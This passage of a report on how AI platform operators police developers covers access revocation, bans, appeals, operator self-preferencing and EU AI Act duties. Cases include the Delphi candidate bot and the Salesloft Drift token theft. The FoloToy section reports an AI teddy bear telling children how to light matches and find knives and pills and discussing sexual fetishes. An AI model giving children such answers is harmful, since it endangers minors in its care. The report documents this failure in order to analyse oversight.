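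Chrome can switch off a malicious extension in browsers that already have it. A skill is a folder of text and scripts, usually with no link that would let the store do the same. When two skill sites removed the 157 malicious skills that researchers had reported, any copies already on users' machines remained. A remote connector is easier to stop, because ChatGPT or Claude makes every call to it and the operator can block those calls. If the operator only removes the listing, a user may still be able to add the server by its address.

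Access tokens are harder to deal with because a connector can involve two sets. Suppose a user connects an outside firm's scheduling tool to Claude. Anthropic holds a token for the firm's server, and the firm may hold another for the user's Google Calendar. If Anthropic bans the firm, it can delete the first token but can't cancel the second, so the firm could go on reading the calendar for months unless the user or Google cancels that token.

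### The candidate bot, January 2024

We Deserve Better, a group raising money for the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips, released a bot in January 2024 that talked with voters in a voice like his. The startup Delphi had built it on OpenAI's technology. The bot told visitors it was an AI tool and not the real Phillips, but OpenAI's rules banned political campaigning. The Washington Post noticed the conflict, according to Spectrum News (2024).

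After the Post asked about the rule, Matt Krisiloff, one of the group's founders, asked Delphi to replace the bot's ChatGPT with open-source models. The new version stayed online until late that Friday, when OpenAI suspended Delphi's account and Delphi switched the bot off. GZERO Media reported that OpenAI had shut the bot down after only a few days. If Krisiloff's account is right, OpenAI couldn't have shut it down directly, because the bot no longer used its model.

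Delphi probably complied because it needed OpenAI for other work. It made chatbots of celebrities and influencers. The Decoder had earlier reported that Delphi's projects apparently used OpenAI's technology, although the company wanted to move to open-source models.

OpenAI accused Delphi of knowingly breaking its rules. Delphi called the violation a mistake, apologised, and barred all political organisations and individuals from its platform. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever restored Delphi's access, but the company survived, and the venture capital firm Sequoia led its next funding round.

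### The Salesloft Drift theft, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent, made by the software company Salesloft, that companies put on their websites. Many of them connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift held access tokens for those connections. Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

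Google's researchers found that the thieves used the tokens to copy Salesforce data from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The thieves also had refresh tokens, which let an app get a new access token when the old one expires, so short expiry times would not have kept them out.

Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and revoked every connection between Drift and Salesforce the next day, according to Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025). The revocation came 12 days after the copying began and two days after the last theft that Google dated, so the thieves may already have had what they wanted.

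Salesloft at first said only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected, according to Daily Security Review's *Salesloft Breach Exposes OAuth Tokens Used in Salesforce Data-Theft Campaign*. But on 9 August the thieves had also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through Drift's email integration, Wiz reports. Google revoked the integration's tokens and disabled it, and Salesforce's app store stopped offering Drift. Each service could cancel only its own tokens, so cutting off Drift's other connections was up to other companies.

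*UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the thieves searched the copied records for more credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Cancelling Drift's tokens did not disable these credentials, so every customer had to search its own records for exposed passwords and keys and replace them.

Salesloft was a victim of the theft, and Salesforce cut it off as a precaution rather than a punishment. Salesforce let Salesloft's other products reconnect in September but kept Drift disabled.

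### FoloToy's teddy bear, November 2025

FoloToy, a toy maker in Singapore, sold a talking teddy bear called Kumma that ran on GPT-4o by default. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, describes tests in which the bear explained how to light matches and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report came out and did not disclose the terms, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The conversations about fetishes used GPT-4o and so passed through OpenAI's servers, but OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after outsiders had published them. It is unknown how many children had heard similar answers by then.

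FoloToy let customers choose which model powered the bear. The bear gave the instructions for lighting matches, along with tips on finding knives and pills, in tests where it ran on a model from the French company Mistral. OpenAI's suspension could not affect conversations that ran on Mistral's model.

FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys, spent what it called a "full week" on review and testing, and put them back on sale that November. Landymore inferred in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy was over, because the toymaker's customer portal now offered GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model. Neither company confirmed this. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported instead that FoloToy's website named Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

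FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 when PIRG asked OpenAI about it for a report in March 2026, but OpenAI replied that FoloToy's access was still revoked, according to Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. FoloToy may have been advertising a model it didn't use, or opened an account under another name. It could also have reached GPT-5.1 through an intermediary with its own account, in which case both companies' statements could be true. OpenAI could investigate by buying a FoloToy bear, saying an unusual sentence to it and searching OpenAI's logs for that sentence.

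The toy did improve. When PIRG retested Kumma in December 2025, the bear no longer taught children to light matches or talked about fetishes. FoloToy had changed both its models and its safety rules, so it's hard to know which change helped. It also had a strong commercial reason to fix the bear before Christmas, whatever OpenAI did. FoloToy says it made the changes through its cloud system, so they would also reach bears already sold.

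### Coming back under a new account

There are no good figures on how many banned developers return, but returning can be easy. When PIRG signed up as a developer for its March 2026 report, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms in under 15 minutes each.

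A banned toy maker could therefore regain access within an hour if it had a second email address and payment card. Anthropic described a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, which is evidence that some abusers replace banned accounts on a large scale and that losing any one account barely hinders them.

An operator can make it harder for a banned developer to return by checking identifiers that are more difficult to replace than an email address. Around 2 November 2026, OpenAI began to limit how many paid ChatGPT accounts could share one device or payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). Requiring ID would be stricter, but a company can still register under a relative's name. For physical products such as toys, the operator could also search shops for those advertised as using its model and check their makers against its list of banned developers. PIRG found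 at least five AI toys online that were advertised as using Google's Gemini, although Google forbids developers to use it in products for minors.

Banned developers can also regain access through resellers. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required its approval for any service that gives other people direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). An app that only uses a model in its own features doesn't need this approval. OpenAI could use the rule to make approved resellers check for banned customers. Illicit resellers won't apply, but OpenAI can now ban them for lacking approval and doesn't have to prove that a particular customer did harm.

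### Moving to another model

Krisiloff's request to Delphi shows how quickly a developer can switch models. He described the request to the Post on Thursday, and a version without ChatGPT was running by Friday. Many model companies accept API calls in OpenAI's format, so a developer may need to change little more than an address, a key and a model name. The developer should then retest the product, because instructions that kept one model polite may not work on another.

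Like identity checks, revocation works best against misuse that needs the most capable models. Someone looking for new flaws in a bank's software could be set back by months if they lost access to such a model. A talking teddy bear or a romance scam bot can run on many models, including open-weight ones to which nobody can revoke access, so a ban mostly adds cost and delay.

Tool suppliers, by contrast, need an agent's users more than its model. A publisher banned from one skill store can upload the same files to another, perhaps one that runs no scanners. Stores could make this harder by exchanging digital fingerprints of the files they remove. An attacker can change a file to alter its fingerprint, but has to do so for every copy.

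### Choosing a penalty

Operators have milder options than closing an account. OpenAI's seven-day warning suits an honest developer, like the one with the homework app, who doesn't know that a user is misusing the model. Lower request limits are a good response to a suspected spammer, who needs to send many requests. But they would not protect a child from an unsafe teddy bear, because a single conversation can cause harm.

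An operator can also restrict one product instead of the developer's whole account. If Delphi had used a separate API key for each bot, OpenAI could have cancelled the candidate bot's key without affecting Delphi's other customers. This approach is fairer when the developer has made an honest mistake, but it gives the operator less leverage. Delphi might have kept the open-source version of the bot running if it had not risked losing its whole account.

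The right amount of warning depends on what the developer could do with the time. A developer with access to users' data can spend the notice period copying it, as apps on Facebook could during their final year of access to data about users' friends. An operator that suspects data theft should therefore suspend access first and hear the developer's side afterwards. An honest developer loses a few days of service but can carry on when access returns. A developer with only a model API key usually has less to gain from delay, unless it is collecting the model's answers to train its own model, in which case a warning could help it finish.

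When there is no urgent danger, longer notice protects the developer's own customers. When OpenAI decided in August 2026 to stop supplying the code editor Cursor, it proposed a shutoff date 76 days away, the longest notice in the contract, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. A small developer on standard terms usually can't negotiate a notice period.

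### Wrongful suspensions and appeals

In early November 2026, many people reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts. 机器之心 found that those hit hardest included people who had resold free API credit, shared accounts, or turned OpenAI's coding product Codex into an unofficial API for others. But some users said they had done none of this. 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) describes Pro subscribers, who pay $200 a month, losing their accounts, and some users said they had received no notice. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) calls the reports unverified. Resellers would have good reason to deny reselling, so we can't tell from the complaints how many closures were mistakes.

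The appeals process has a flaw. According to 机器之心, users appeal through a link in the email that tells them about the closure, and some people said they never got the email. An operator could avoid this by showing the reason and the appeal form when a suspended user tries to sign in.

At least one earlier closure was a mistake. OpenAI had banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" because he took software apart to study how it worked. It restored his account after 11 days, apologised, and said it had never prohibited this kind of work. A researcher can probably get through 11 days without one model, but a three-person firm whose only product depends on it might lose most of its customers. Even a low error rate is likely to affect many accounts. If 1% of the 1.45 million bans that Anthropic reported for the second half of 2025 were wrong, that would be 14,500 accounts.

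An operator could offer faster appeals to developers whose products have many paying users, since a mistaken cutoff harms more people. It could also let the product run at a reduced rate until a person has reviewed the case, unless the suspected harm is severe. It should tell the developer which rule they broke and roughly when. This would give a dishonest developer some help avoiding detection next time, but an honest developer needs this information to find the bug or customer that caused the problem.

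Suspended developers also need their own files. Some people affected in November said they had lost saved chats, and 机器之心 mentions half-finished projects and work for clients. The operator could let suspended developers download their files without letting them use the model, and withhold only material that is itself dangerous or illegal.

A developer can protect itself against a ban by arranging a second supplier and testing its product on both. This is sensible for any firm that depends on one model, but a ban will barely disrupt a scammer who has done the same.

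### Telling users

People who use a banned product may need to act, but the platform operator often can't contact them. OpenAI doesn't know which families own a Kumma bear, so it has to rely on FoloToy, journalists or a consumer group to tell parents what the bear said.

The Drift case shows why the content of a notice matters. On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens, but did not tell them that thieves had stolen those tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google publicly warned of the theft on 26 August. A company that had only Salesloft's first notice could have reconnected Drift, assumed the problem was solved, and left its cloud keys unchanged for six more days while the thieves searched for them.

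A useful notice would therefore give the dates, the types of data exposed and the other passwords or keys to replace. The operator knows which users had connected a banned connector and can write to them directly. The notice could link to the page where users can cancel the developer's access to their mail or calendar, which the operator can't do for them.

### Sharing bans between companies

A developer banned by one company can apply to another, which may not know about the ban. Payment companies have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Mastercard's MATCH list records merchants whose accounts banks have closed for reasons such as fraud. Banks check it before they accept a new merchant, and an entry normally lasts five years. A merchant on the list can find it very hard to accept cards, even if the bank listed it by mistake.

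Model companies already exchange some information about serious cases. Anthropic shared what it learned about the ShinyHunters criminals with other companies, and WhatsApp tipped off OpenAI about a Cambodian scam network. A permanent list would be more consistent than these tips, but each error would do much more harm. The security researcher who lost access to OpenAI's models for 11 days could have lost access to all the leading models, and for longer if the other companies were slow to correct their records.

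Delphi is a good test case for such a list. OpenAI suspended the company in January 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic's Anthology Fund took part in its $16 million funding round (startupsignals, *Delphi*). A five-year ban by every company over one political bot would have been far too harsh, because Delphi had apologised and changed its rules.

A shared list should therefore cover only confirmed and serious abuse, such as fraud, stolen keys or the sexual exploitation of children. Companies should tell developers when they add them to the list, and entries should expire. Each company should treat an entry as a reason to investigate and make its own decision, partly because competitors who agree to refuse the same customer may break competition law. The list would have to include payment cards, devices and web domains as well as names, or a banned developer could avoid it by registering a new company.

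## Can platform companies be trusted to police developers?

Every control that platform operators run, including a shared ban list, is only as fair as the operators themselves. An operator earns money from the developers it judges and may also sell products that compete with theirs. When it misses an abuser, strangers suffer most of the harm.

### Too lenient and too strict

Suppose a developer brings an operator $100,000 in profit a year, and there is a 5% chance that the developer is defrauding people of $10 million. The public's expected loss is $500,000. If a scandal would cost the operator $1 million, the operator's expected loss is $50,000, so it does better by keeping the developer without investigating. Suppose another developer is harmless and equally profitable, but its coding tool takes $300,000 a year in profit from the operator's own tool. The operator would gain $200,000 a year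 by removing that developer, and could use a vague safety rule as an excuse.

Real companies have more complicated motives. *The Enterprise of Platform Governance Development*, a book chapter on why platforms struggle to control their users, distinguishes harms a platform profits from, such as manipulative advertising, from harms that also hurt the platform, such as fraud. Even a company with a long-term interest in stopping fraud may employ people who don't share it. Engineers on "growth" teams earn rewards for any increase in activity, and the stock market can push executives towards short-term profit.

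The chapter also offers a more innocent explanation for weak policing. A company can easily look up almost anything that happens on its platform, but it has much more trouble telling whether what it sees is harmful, especially in a country its staff don't know well. Failing to catch an abuser therefore doesn't prove that the company was greedy.

Operators also have the means to favour themselves. *The Technicity of Platform Governance* (van der Vlist, Helmond and colleagues, 2021), a study of Facebook's developer documentation, argues that API design is itself a way of governing developers. The owner decides what the API offers, so a technical change can end a business built on it. The study also describes "platform envelopment", in which an owner uses its power over dependent companies to enter their market.

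Facebook was too lenient with some apps and too strict with others over the same kind of data. In January 2013 Twitter launched Vine, an app for short videos that helped users find their Facebook friends. Facebook cut off Vine's access to friends' data on the day it launched, with Mark Zuckerberg's approval, according to emails that a British parliamentary committee published in 2018. Facebook kept giving friends' data to other apps, including Kogan's quiz the following year, though a reviewer concerned only with privacy would have worried more about the quiz than about Vine.

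Sometimes a competitor does misbehave. Power Ventures combined people's social networks on one page, and users let it log in to their accounts. It offered them $100 for signing up 100 friends and used their Facebook accounts to send those friends promotional messages. *Storming Zuckerberg's Castle*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, recounts how Facebook sued and won. A US appeals court accepted that users had arguably given permission, but held that Facebook had withdrawn it with a cease-and-desist letter. The ruling protected people from spam, but it also let an operator overrule users who want an outside service to act in their accounts, as many AI agents now do.

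### Epic against Apple

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020. Apple required developers to sell digital goods in their apps through its own payment system, where its standard commission was 30%. It also banned them from linking to other ways to pay. Apple defended its control of the App Store partly on security grounds.

In 2021, the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed the antitrust claims and let Apple keep its rule on payments inside apps, according to a later appeal ruling in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026). But she found that the ban on links broke California's unfair competition law by preventing users from making an informed choice, and she ordered Apple to allow links.

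Apple allowed developers to link to outside payment pages in January 2024, but it took a 27% commission on anything a user bought there in the week after following a link, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026). On a $10 sale inside the app, a developer would pay Apple $3.00. Through a link, it would pay Apple $2.70 and a card processor that charges 2.9% plus 30 cents another $0.59. The total would be $3.29, which is 29 cents more than selling inside the app.

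Apple also restricted the design of links and showed users a warning before they left the app. In internal messages that the judge later quoted, an employee favoured the words "external website" because they sounded scary and executives would love them. Some warning is reasonable, since scammers send people to fake payment pages. But users can't tell a safety warning from a sales tactic when the company that writes it profits if they turn back.

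In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt and banned any commission on linked purchases. That December the appeals court upheld the contempt finding but said a permanent ban on all commissions went too far. Apple may eventually charge for its intellectual property, but not for the security and privacy features it offers to external links, according to Perkins Coie's *Epic v. Apple*. It can't charge until the trial court approves a rate. Apple has proposed 5% to 15%, and Epic argues for zero.

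The US Supreme Court will hear arguments in Apple's appeal on 11 January 2027. The narrow question in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) is whether a court can punish a company for violating an order's "spirit" when the text doesn't mention what the company did. Thirty-two states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft support Epic, according to Levytam's *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (2026).

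A win for Apple would make it harder for courts to stop an operator from favouring itself, because a judge would have to anticipate every fee, delay and warning screen that the operator could use to defeat an order.

### The Digital Markets Act and its security exception

The European Union tries to set such rules in advance. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 covers "gatekeepers", very large companies whose services many businesses need to reach customers. Apple and Google, for instance, must give outside developers free and equally effective access to the phone system features that Apple's and Google's own products use.

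A gatekeeper may still protect the integrity of its system, but only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, and it has to justify them. Suppose a watchmaker wants to show iPhone notifications on its watch. Apple could require the watch to encrypt them, but Apple would have much more trouble defending a refusal if its own watch already showed them.

In March 2025 the European Commission specified how Apple had to open nine connectivity features, including notifications for other companies' watches. It also told Apple to give developers better technical documentation and a more predictable timetable for handling their requests. Apple challenged the decisions in court.

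Apple said in December 2024 that Meta had made 15 requests for access, and that some could expose users' messages and photos. Meta replied that Apple was using privacy as an excuse for blocking competition. Apple had a product to protect and Meta had a poor record with data, so neither was a neutral judge of the risk. Apple has also held some features back from EU users, such as controlling an iPhone from a Mac, and blamed the Digital Markets Act. The delay could reflect a real security problem or be a way to pressure the European Commission.

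The DMA can also apply to AI products. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify how Google should give competing AI services access to the Android features that its Gemini assistant uses. The DMA's list of services includes virtual assistants and cloud computing but doesn't name model APIs, so it is less clear how the law would apply to a developer who loses an API key.

### Anthropic's cut-offs of Windsurf and OpenAI

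In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, which made AI coding software. Windsurf's chief executive said his company had less than five days' notice. News reports at the time said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners.

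Anthropic didn't accuse Windsurf of misuse. Critics saw the decision as a warning to every developer who depends on a model company that also sells applications, because Anthropic's own Claude Code competed with Windsurf. Later events fit Kaplan's explanation better. After OpenAI's purchase fell through, Cognition, another coding company, bought Windsurf in July, and Claude soon returned to the product, even though it still competed with Claude Code. Windsurf's customers had still lost a service because of a purchase that was never completed.

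Later that summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own API access. It said OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, and that its terms banned customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that companies routinely test one another's models to measure progress and improve safety, and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

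The ban on building competing products has an obvious commercial purpose, and Anthropic is entitled to protect its work from copying. But almost any software company could come to compete with a firm that sells a general-purpose model. The exception for safety testing matters because competitors have the skill and the motive to find faults that a model's maker would prefer not to publicise.

After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI proposed giving Cursor 76 days' notice before cutting off its access. This shows that a company can refuse to supply a competitor and still give the competitor's customers more than a week to adapt.

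### Outside agents on Claude subscriptions

Anthropic sells Claude mainly through subscriptions, which charge a flat monthly fee for a limited amount of use, and through its API, which charges for every token. Agents such as OpenClaw and coding tools such as OpenCode let people use Claude through a subscription, which was much cheaper for heavy users. Anthropic repeatedly changed how it treated these tools.

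| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Developer documentation already barred products from using subscription limits without approval |
| January 2026 | A change on Anthropic's servers stopped several outside tools from working with subscriptions |
| February 2026 | Revised terms restricted subscription logins to Claude Code and Claude.ai |
| April 2026 | Users of outside agents had to pay API rates or buy extra usage |
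| May 2026 | Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for automated use, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan |
| June 2026 | Anthropic paused that plan on the day it was due to begin |
| October 2026 | Max, Ultra and Team plans gained monthly API credits |

凤凰网's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026) describes the January to April steps and reports that Anthropic cited "outsized strain" on its infrastructure. People had left OpenClaw running day and night, and by one estimate more than 135,000 copies were running. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* adds that Anthropic never fully blocked Claude in OpenClaw in April, because users could still pay by the token.

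Critics saw an attempt to tie customers to Claude Code. *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (Junaid, 2026) complains that its author prefers OpenCode but can't use his subscription with it, and argues that captive customers give Anthropic less reason to fix its own tool. The blog post is one customer's view, but the price difference does give Claude Code an advantage unrelated to its quality.

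Strain is a believable reason for limiting agents that run continuously, but Anthropic could address it by limiting how much each subscriber uses, whichever program sends the requests. The plan it paused in June came closer to this, since the separate credit would have covered Claude Code's automated mode as well as outside apps built on Anthropic's developer kit. Ordinary Claude Code sessions, however, would still have drawn on the subscription.

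Anthropic's current rules are hard to follow. According to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, outside apps still draw on a user's subscription limits. But its *Legal and compliance* forbids outside developers from offering Claude.ai login or sending their users' requests through subscription accounts. A note for developers allows exceptions that Anthropic has approved in advance, but doesn't explain how Anthropic chooses them. Unpublished exceptions make favouritism possible, and they prevent an honest operator from showing that it has treated developers fairly.

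### What researchers and small developers lose

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook and Twitter severely restricted the data available through their APIs, which the media researcher Axel Bruns called the "APIcalypse". Van der Vlist and colleagues note that the restrictions damaged research on abuse, hate speech and disinformation, because academics had used the same APIs as commercial developers. The restrictions protected users from another developer like Kogan, but made it harder for outsiders to check how well the platforms were policing themselves.

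Platform companies can cite privacy to keep critics out. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with a browser extension that volunteers had installed to record the adverts they saw. Facebook cited privacy and its duties under the FTC's order, but an FTC official wrote to Zuckerberg that the order didn't prohibit good-faith research. *Storming Zuckerberg's Castle* accepts that refusing access on privacy grounds often helps companies avoid scrutiny, but adds that Facebook also had a real reason for caution after Cambridge Analytica.

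Small developers also lose out because fixed compliance burdens take up a larger share of their resources, as with Google's Gmail assessments. If identity checks, privacy documents and yearly certificates take 100 hours, that is 5% of a lone programmer's working year but 0.01% of the hours worked in a year at a company with 500 employees. A developer who lists one tool in several directories may have to repeat much of the work for each.

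An operator that competes with small developers may not mind if its requirements burden them. It can reduce that burden without weakening its standards, for instance by accepting another directory's recent assessment or requiring less from developers whose tools read no private data.

### Remedies and their results

Since July 2020, EU law has generally required app stores and marketplaces to give a business written reasons for a suspension and 30 days' notice before ending its access. These platforms must also disclose any special treatment of their own products. A European Commission review in 2023 found that compliance was poor and that many businesses didn't know their rights. The rules probably don't cover an ordinary model API, which doesn't connect sellers with consumers. Under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, online platforms send their reasons for removing content to a public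 database. Outsiders can count these decisions but usually can't check them, because the entries leave out the content itself.

Apple agreed to publish a yearly transparency report when it settled a case with US developers in 2021. For 2022 it reported 18,412 appeals against app removals and 616 restored apps, or about 3%. The low rate could mean that Apple rarely removes apps by mistake or that its appeals process rarely corrects mistakes. An outside reviewer could find out by examining a random sample of rejected appeals. Operators could also make favouritism easier to detect by reporting how many of the developers they removed competed with their own products.

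**Equal treatment.** The French competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over a privacy feature that requires apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps. The authority accepted the feature's aim but objected that outside publishers effectively had to ask twice, while Apple at first didn't ask users of its own apps at all. It found that the feature harmed small publishers most.

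Equal treatment can also spread risk. Under a 2009 commitment to the EU, Microsoft gives outside security companies the same deep access to Windows as its own security products. In July 2024 a faulty update from one of these companies, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million computers, and Microsoft cited the commitment as a reason it couldn't restrict such access. But the commitment required only equal access, so Microsoft could have restricted outside companies by placing the same limits on its own products. An AI company could follow the same principle by making its own connectors pass the review it requires of others.

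**Outside appeal.** Developers can go to court, but Epic's case has lasted six years, and a small firm couldn't afford that. Since 2020, Meta has funded an independent Oversight Board, and it must follow the board's rulings on individual posts. The board has overturned Meta in most cases, but it picks a small number of difficult ones, so this doesn't reveal Meta's usual error rate. It doesn't hear disputes about developers' API access. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users take disputes to certified outside bodies, but platforms don't have to accept the result. A suspended developer would benefit more from a binding decision within two weeks than from a perfect one after two years.

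**Independent auditors.** PricewaterhouseCoopers, which assessed Facebook under the FTC's 2012 order, concluded that the company's privacy controls worked effectively from early 2015 to early 2017, a period in which newspapers reported on Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, which had to rely heavily on what the company told it. The 2019 order therefore let the FTC approve and remove assessors, and barred assessors from relying mainly on management's assurances. An auditor of an AI company would need similar independence, and should choose for itself which developers' files to examine.

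**Protected access for researchers.** Letting platforms share data with researchers voluntarily has worked badly. Facebook helped launch a data-sharing project called Social Science One in 2018, but took almost two years to deliver its main dataset. In 2021 it admitted that the data left out about half of its US users. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily proposed a US law that would require large platforms to share data with vetted researchers and protect the platforms from lawsuits for sharing it. Senators introduced versions in 2021 and 2023, but neither passed. *Storming Zuckerberg's Castle* points out that US immunity wouldn't protect a platform from claims under foreign law, and many datasets include people from several countries.

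The EU has gone further. Since October 2025, it has let vetted researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms to study serious risks. In December 2025, the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Researchers have been able to count malicious skills because many skill registries are public. They have no comparable view of how connectors behave inside ChatGPT or Claude. Operators could give researchers figures on the types of data each connector receives, the complaints against it and the time taken to act on those complaints, without revealing any conversations. A regulator or university body should choose the researchers, because an operator could exclude its critics.

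## Who is responsible in law?

Platform operators write and enforce most of the controls described so far, but someone who has been harmed also needs to know who is legally responsible. That may be the company that made the model, the developer that built a product on it, or the supplier of a tool that an agent called. The European Union has divided many duties among them in advance, while the United States has left more of this to agencies, states and courts.

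### Model makers and product builders under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most duties on "providers", who develop a model or an AI system, or have one developed, and release it under their own name. In the travel agency example, the model company is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the chat assistant, and the agency that uses the assistant is its "deployer". The Act also covers providers outside the EU if they release their products in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

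Under Article 53, a model maker must provide documentation to developers who want to build on its model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what the documentation should cover, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, what a product needs to run it, and where the training data came from. The maker must provide the documentation without waiting for a request and keep it up to date. The maker of a free, open-source model is exempt unless the model has "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

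*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) finds no direct duty on developers to tell the original provider when they give a system a new purpose.

A company that uses a model for a new purpose can take on heavy legal duties. Schnurr gives the example of a company that builds a recruiting tool through an API. The tool sends the model a job description and a batch of CVs, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company hasn't altered the model, but under Article 25 of the EU AI Act it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. It must then manage the system's risks, document how it works, allow for human oversight and assess whether the system complies with the Act.

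Other cases are less clear. Suppose an employer gives all its staff a general AI assistant, and the personnel department starts using it to summarise and compare CVs. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary employers into providers of high-risk systems. Schnurr wrote for CERRE, a think tank whose series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and large companies may prefer a high threshold. But the rule fits agents badly, because it depends on somebody having decided what the system is for. An agent could begin comparing candidates as one step in a broader task without anyone having chosen that purpose.

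The Commission's draft guidelines would treat linked agents as high-risk when their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. This would stop a developer from avoiding the rules by splitting a recruiting tool into several harmless-looking parts, but it wouldn't settle which developer is responsible for the whole system when several build its parts.

### Changes made in July 2026

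The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the high-risk rules and rewrote parts of Article 25. The law firm Steptoe points out that the regulation did not delay the duties of general-purpose model makers. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, it also did not delay the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Makers of newly released general-purpose models must document them and inform developers |
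| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine those makers; providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are talking to an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on certain systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Makers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply too |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment |
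| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices |

The December 2026 ban covers products designed for abuse. It also prohibits a provider from releasing a system without reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable result. The developer of a photo app must therefore ensure that safeguards exist, either its own or the model maker's.

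When a developer turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider is no longer responsible for that version but must help the developer. Under the rewritten article, this help includes technical documents, details of known weaknesses and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

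A separate paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool or service for it to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. It has no opt-out for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses. Schnurr pointed out the mismatch before the amendment became final, and the final text keeps it. A model company whose terms forbid recruiting tools might still owe help to a developer who built one anyway.

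Breaking either duty can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower limit applies, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million would face at most €300,000.

Different authorities may supervise the model and the product. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models and usually also products that the same corporate group builds on them. If an independent developer built the product, a national authority normally supervises it. An investigation of the talking teddy bear could therefore need one authority for the model and another for the toy.

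### When a developer becomes a model maker

A developer can also alter the model itself, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats the developer as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant, which roughly means that the added training used more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

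If the original model took 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A product built only on prompts and tools adds no training, so it never reaches the threshold, whatever the product does.

Ordinary fine-tuning also falls far below the threshold. Training computation is commonly estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a developer would have to train on about 5.6 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/55,000 of the threshold.

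Developers often don't know how much computation the original took. If they can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for others. Oddly, this lets developers who know the figure use more computation on the largest models. If the original took 10²⁶ operations, they may use ten times as much as developers who don't know.

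A developer that crosses the threshold generally has to document only its own changes. But if the original model has systemic risk, the developer must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

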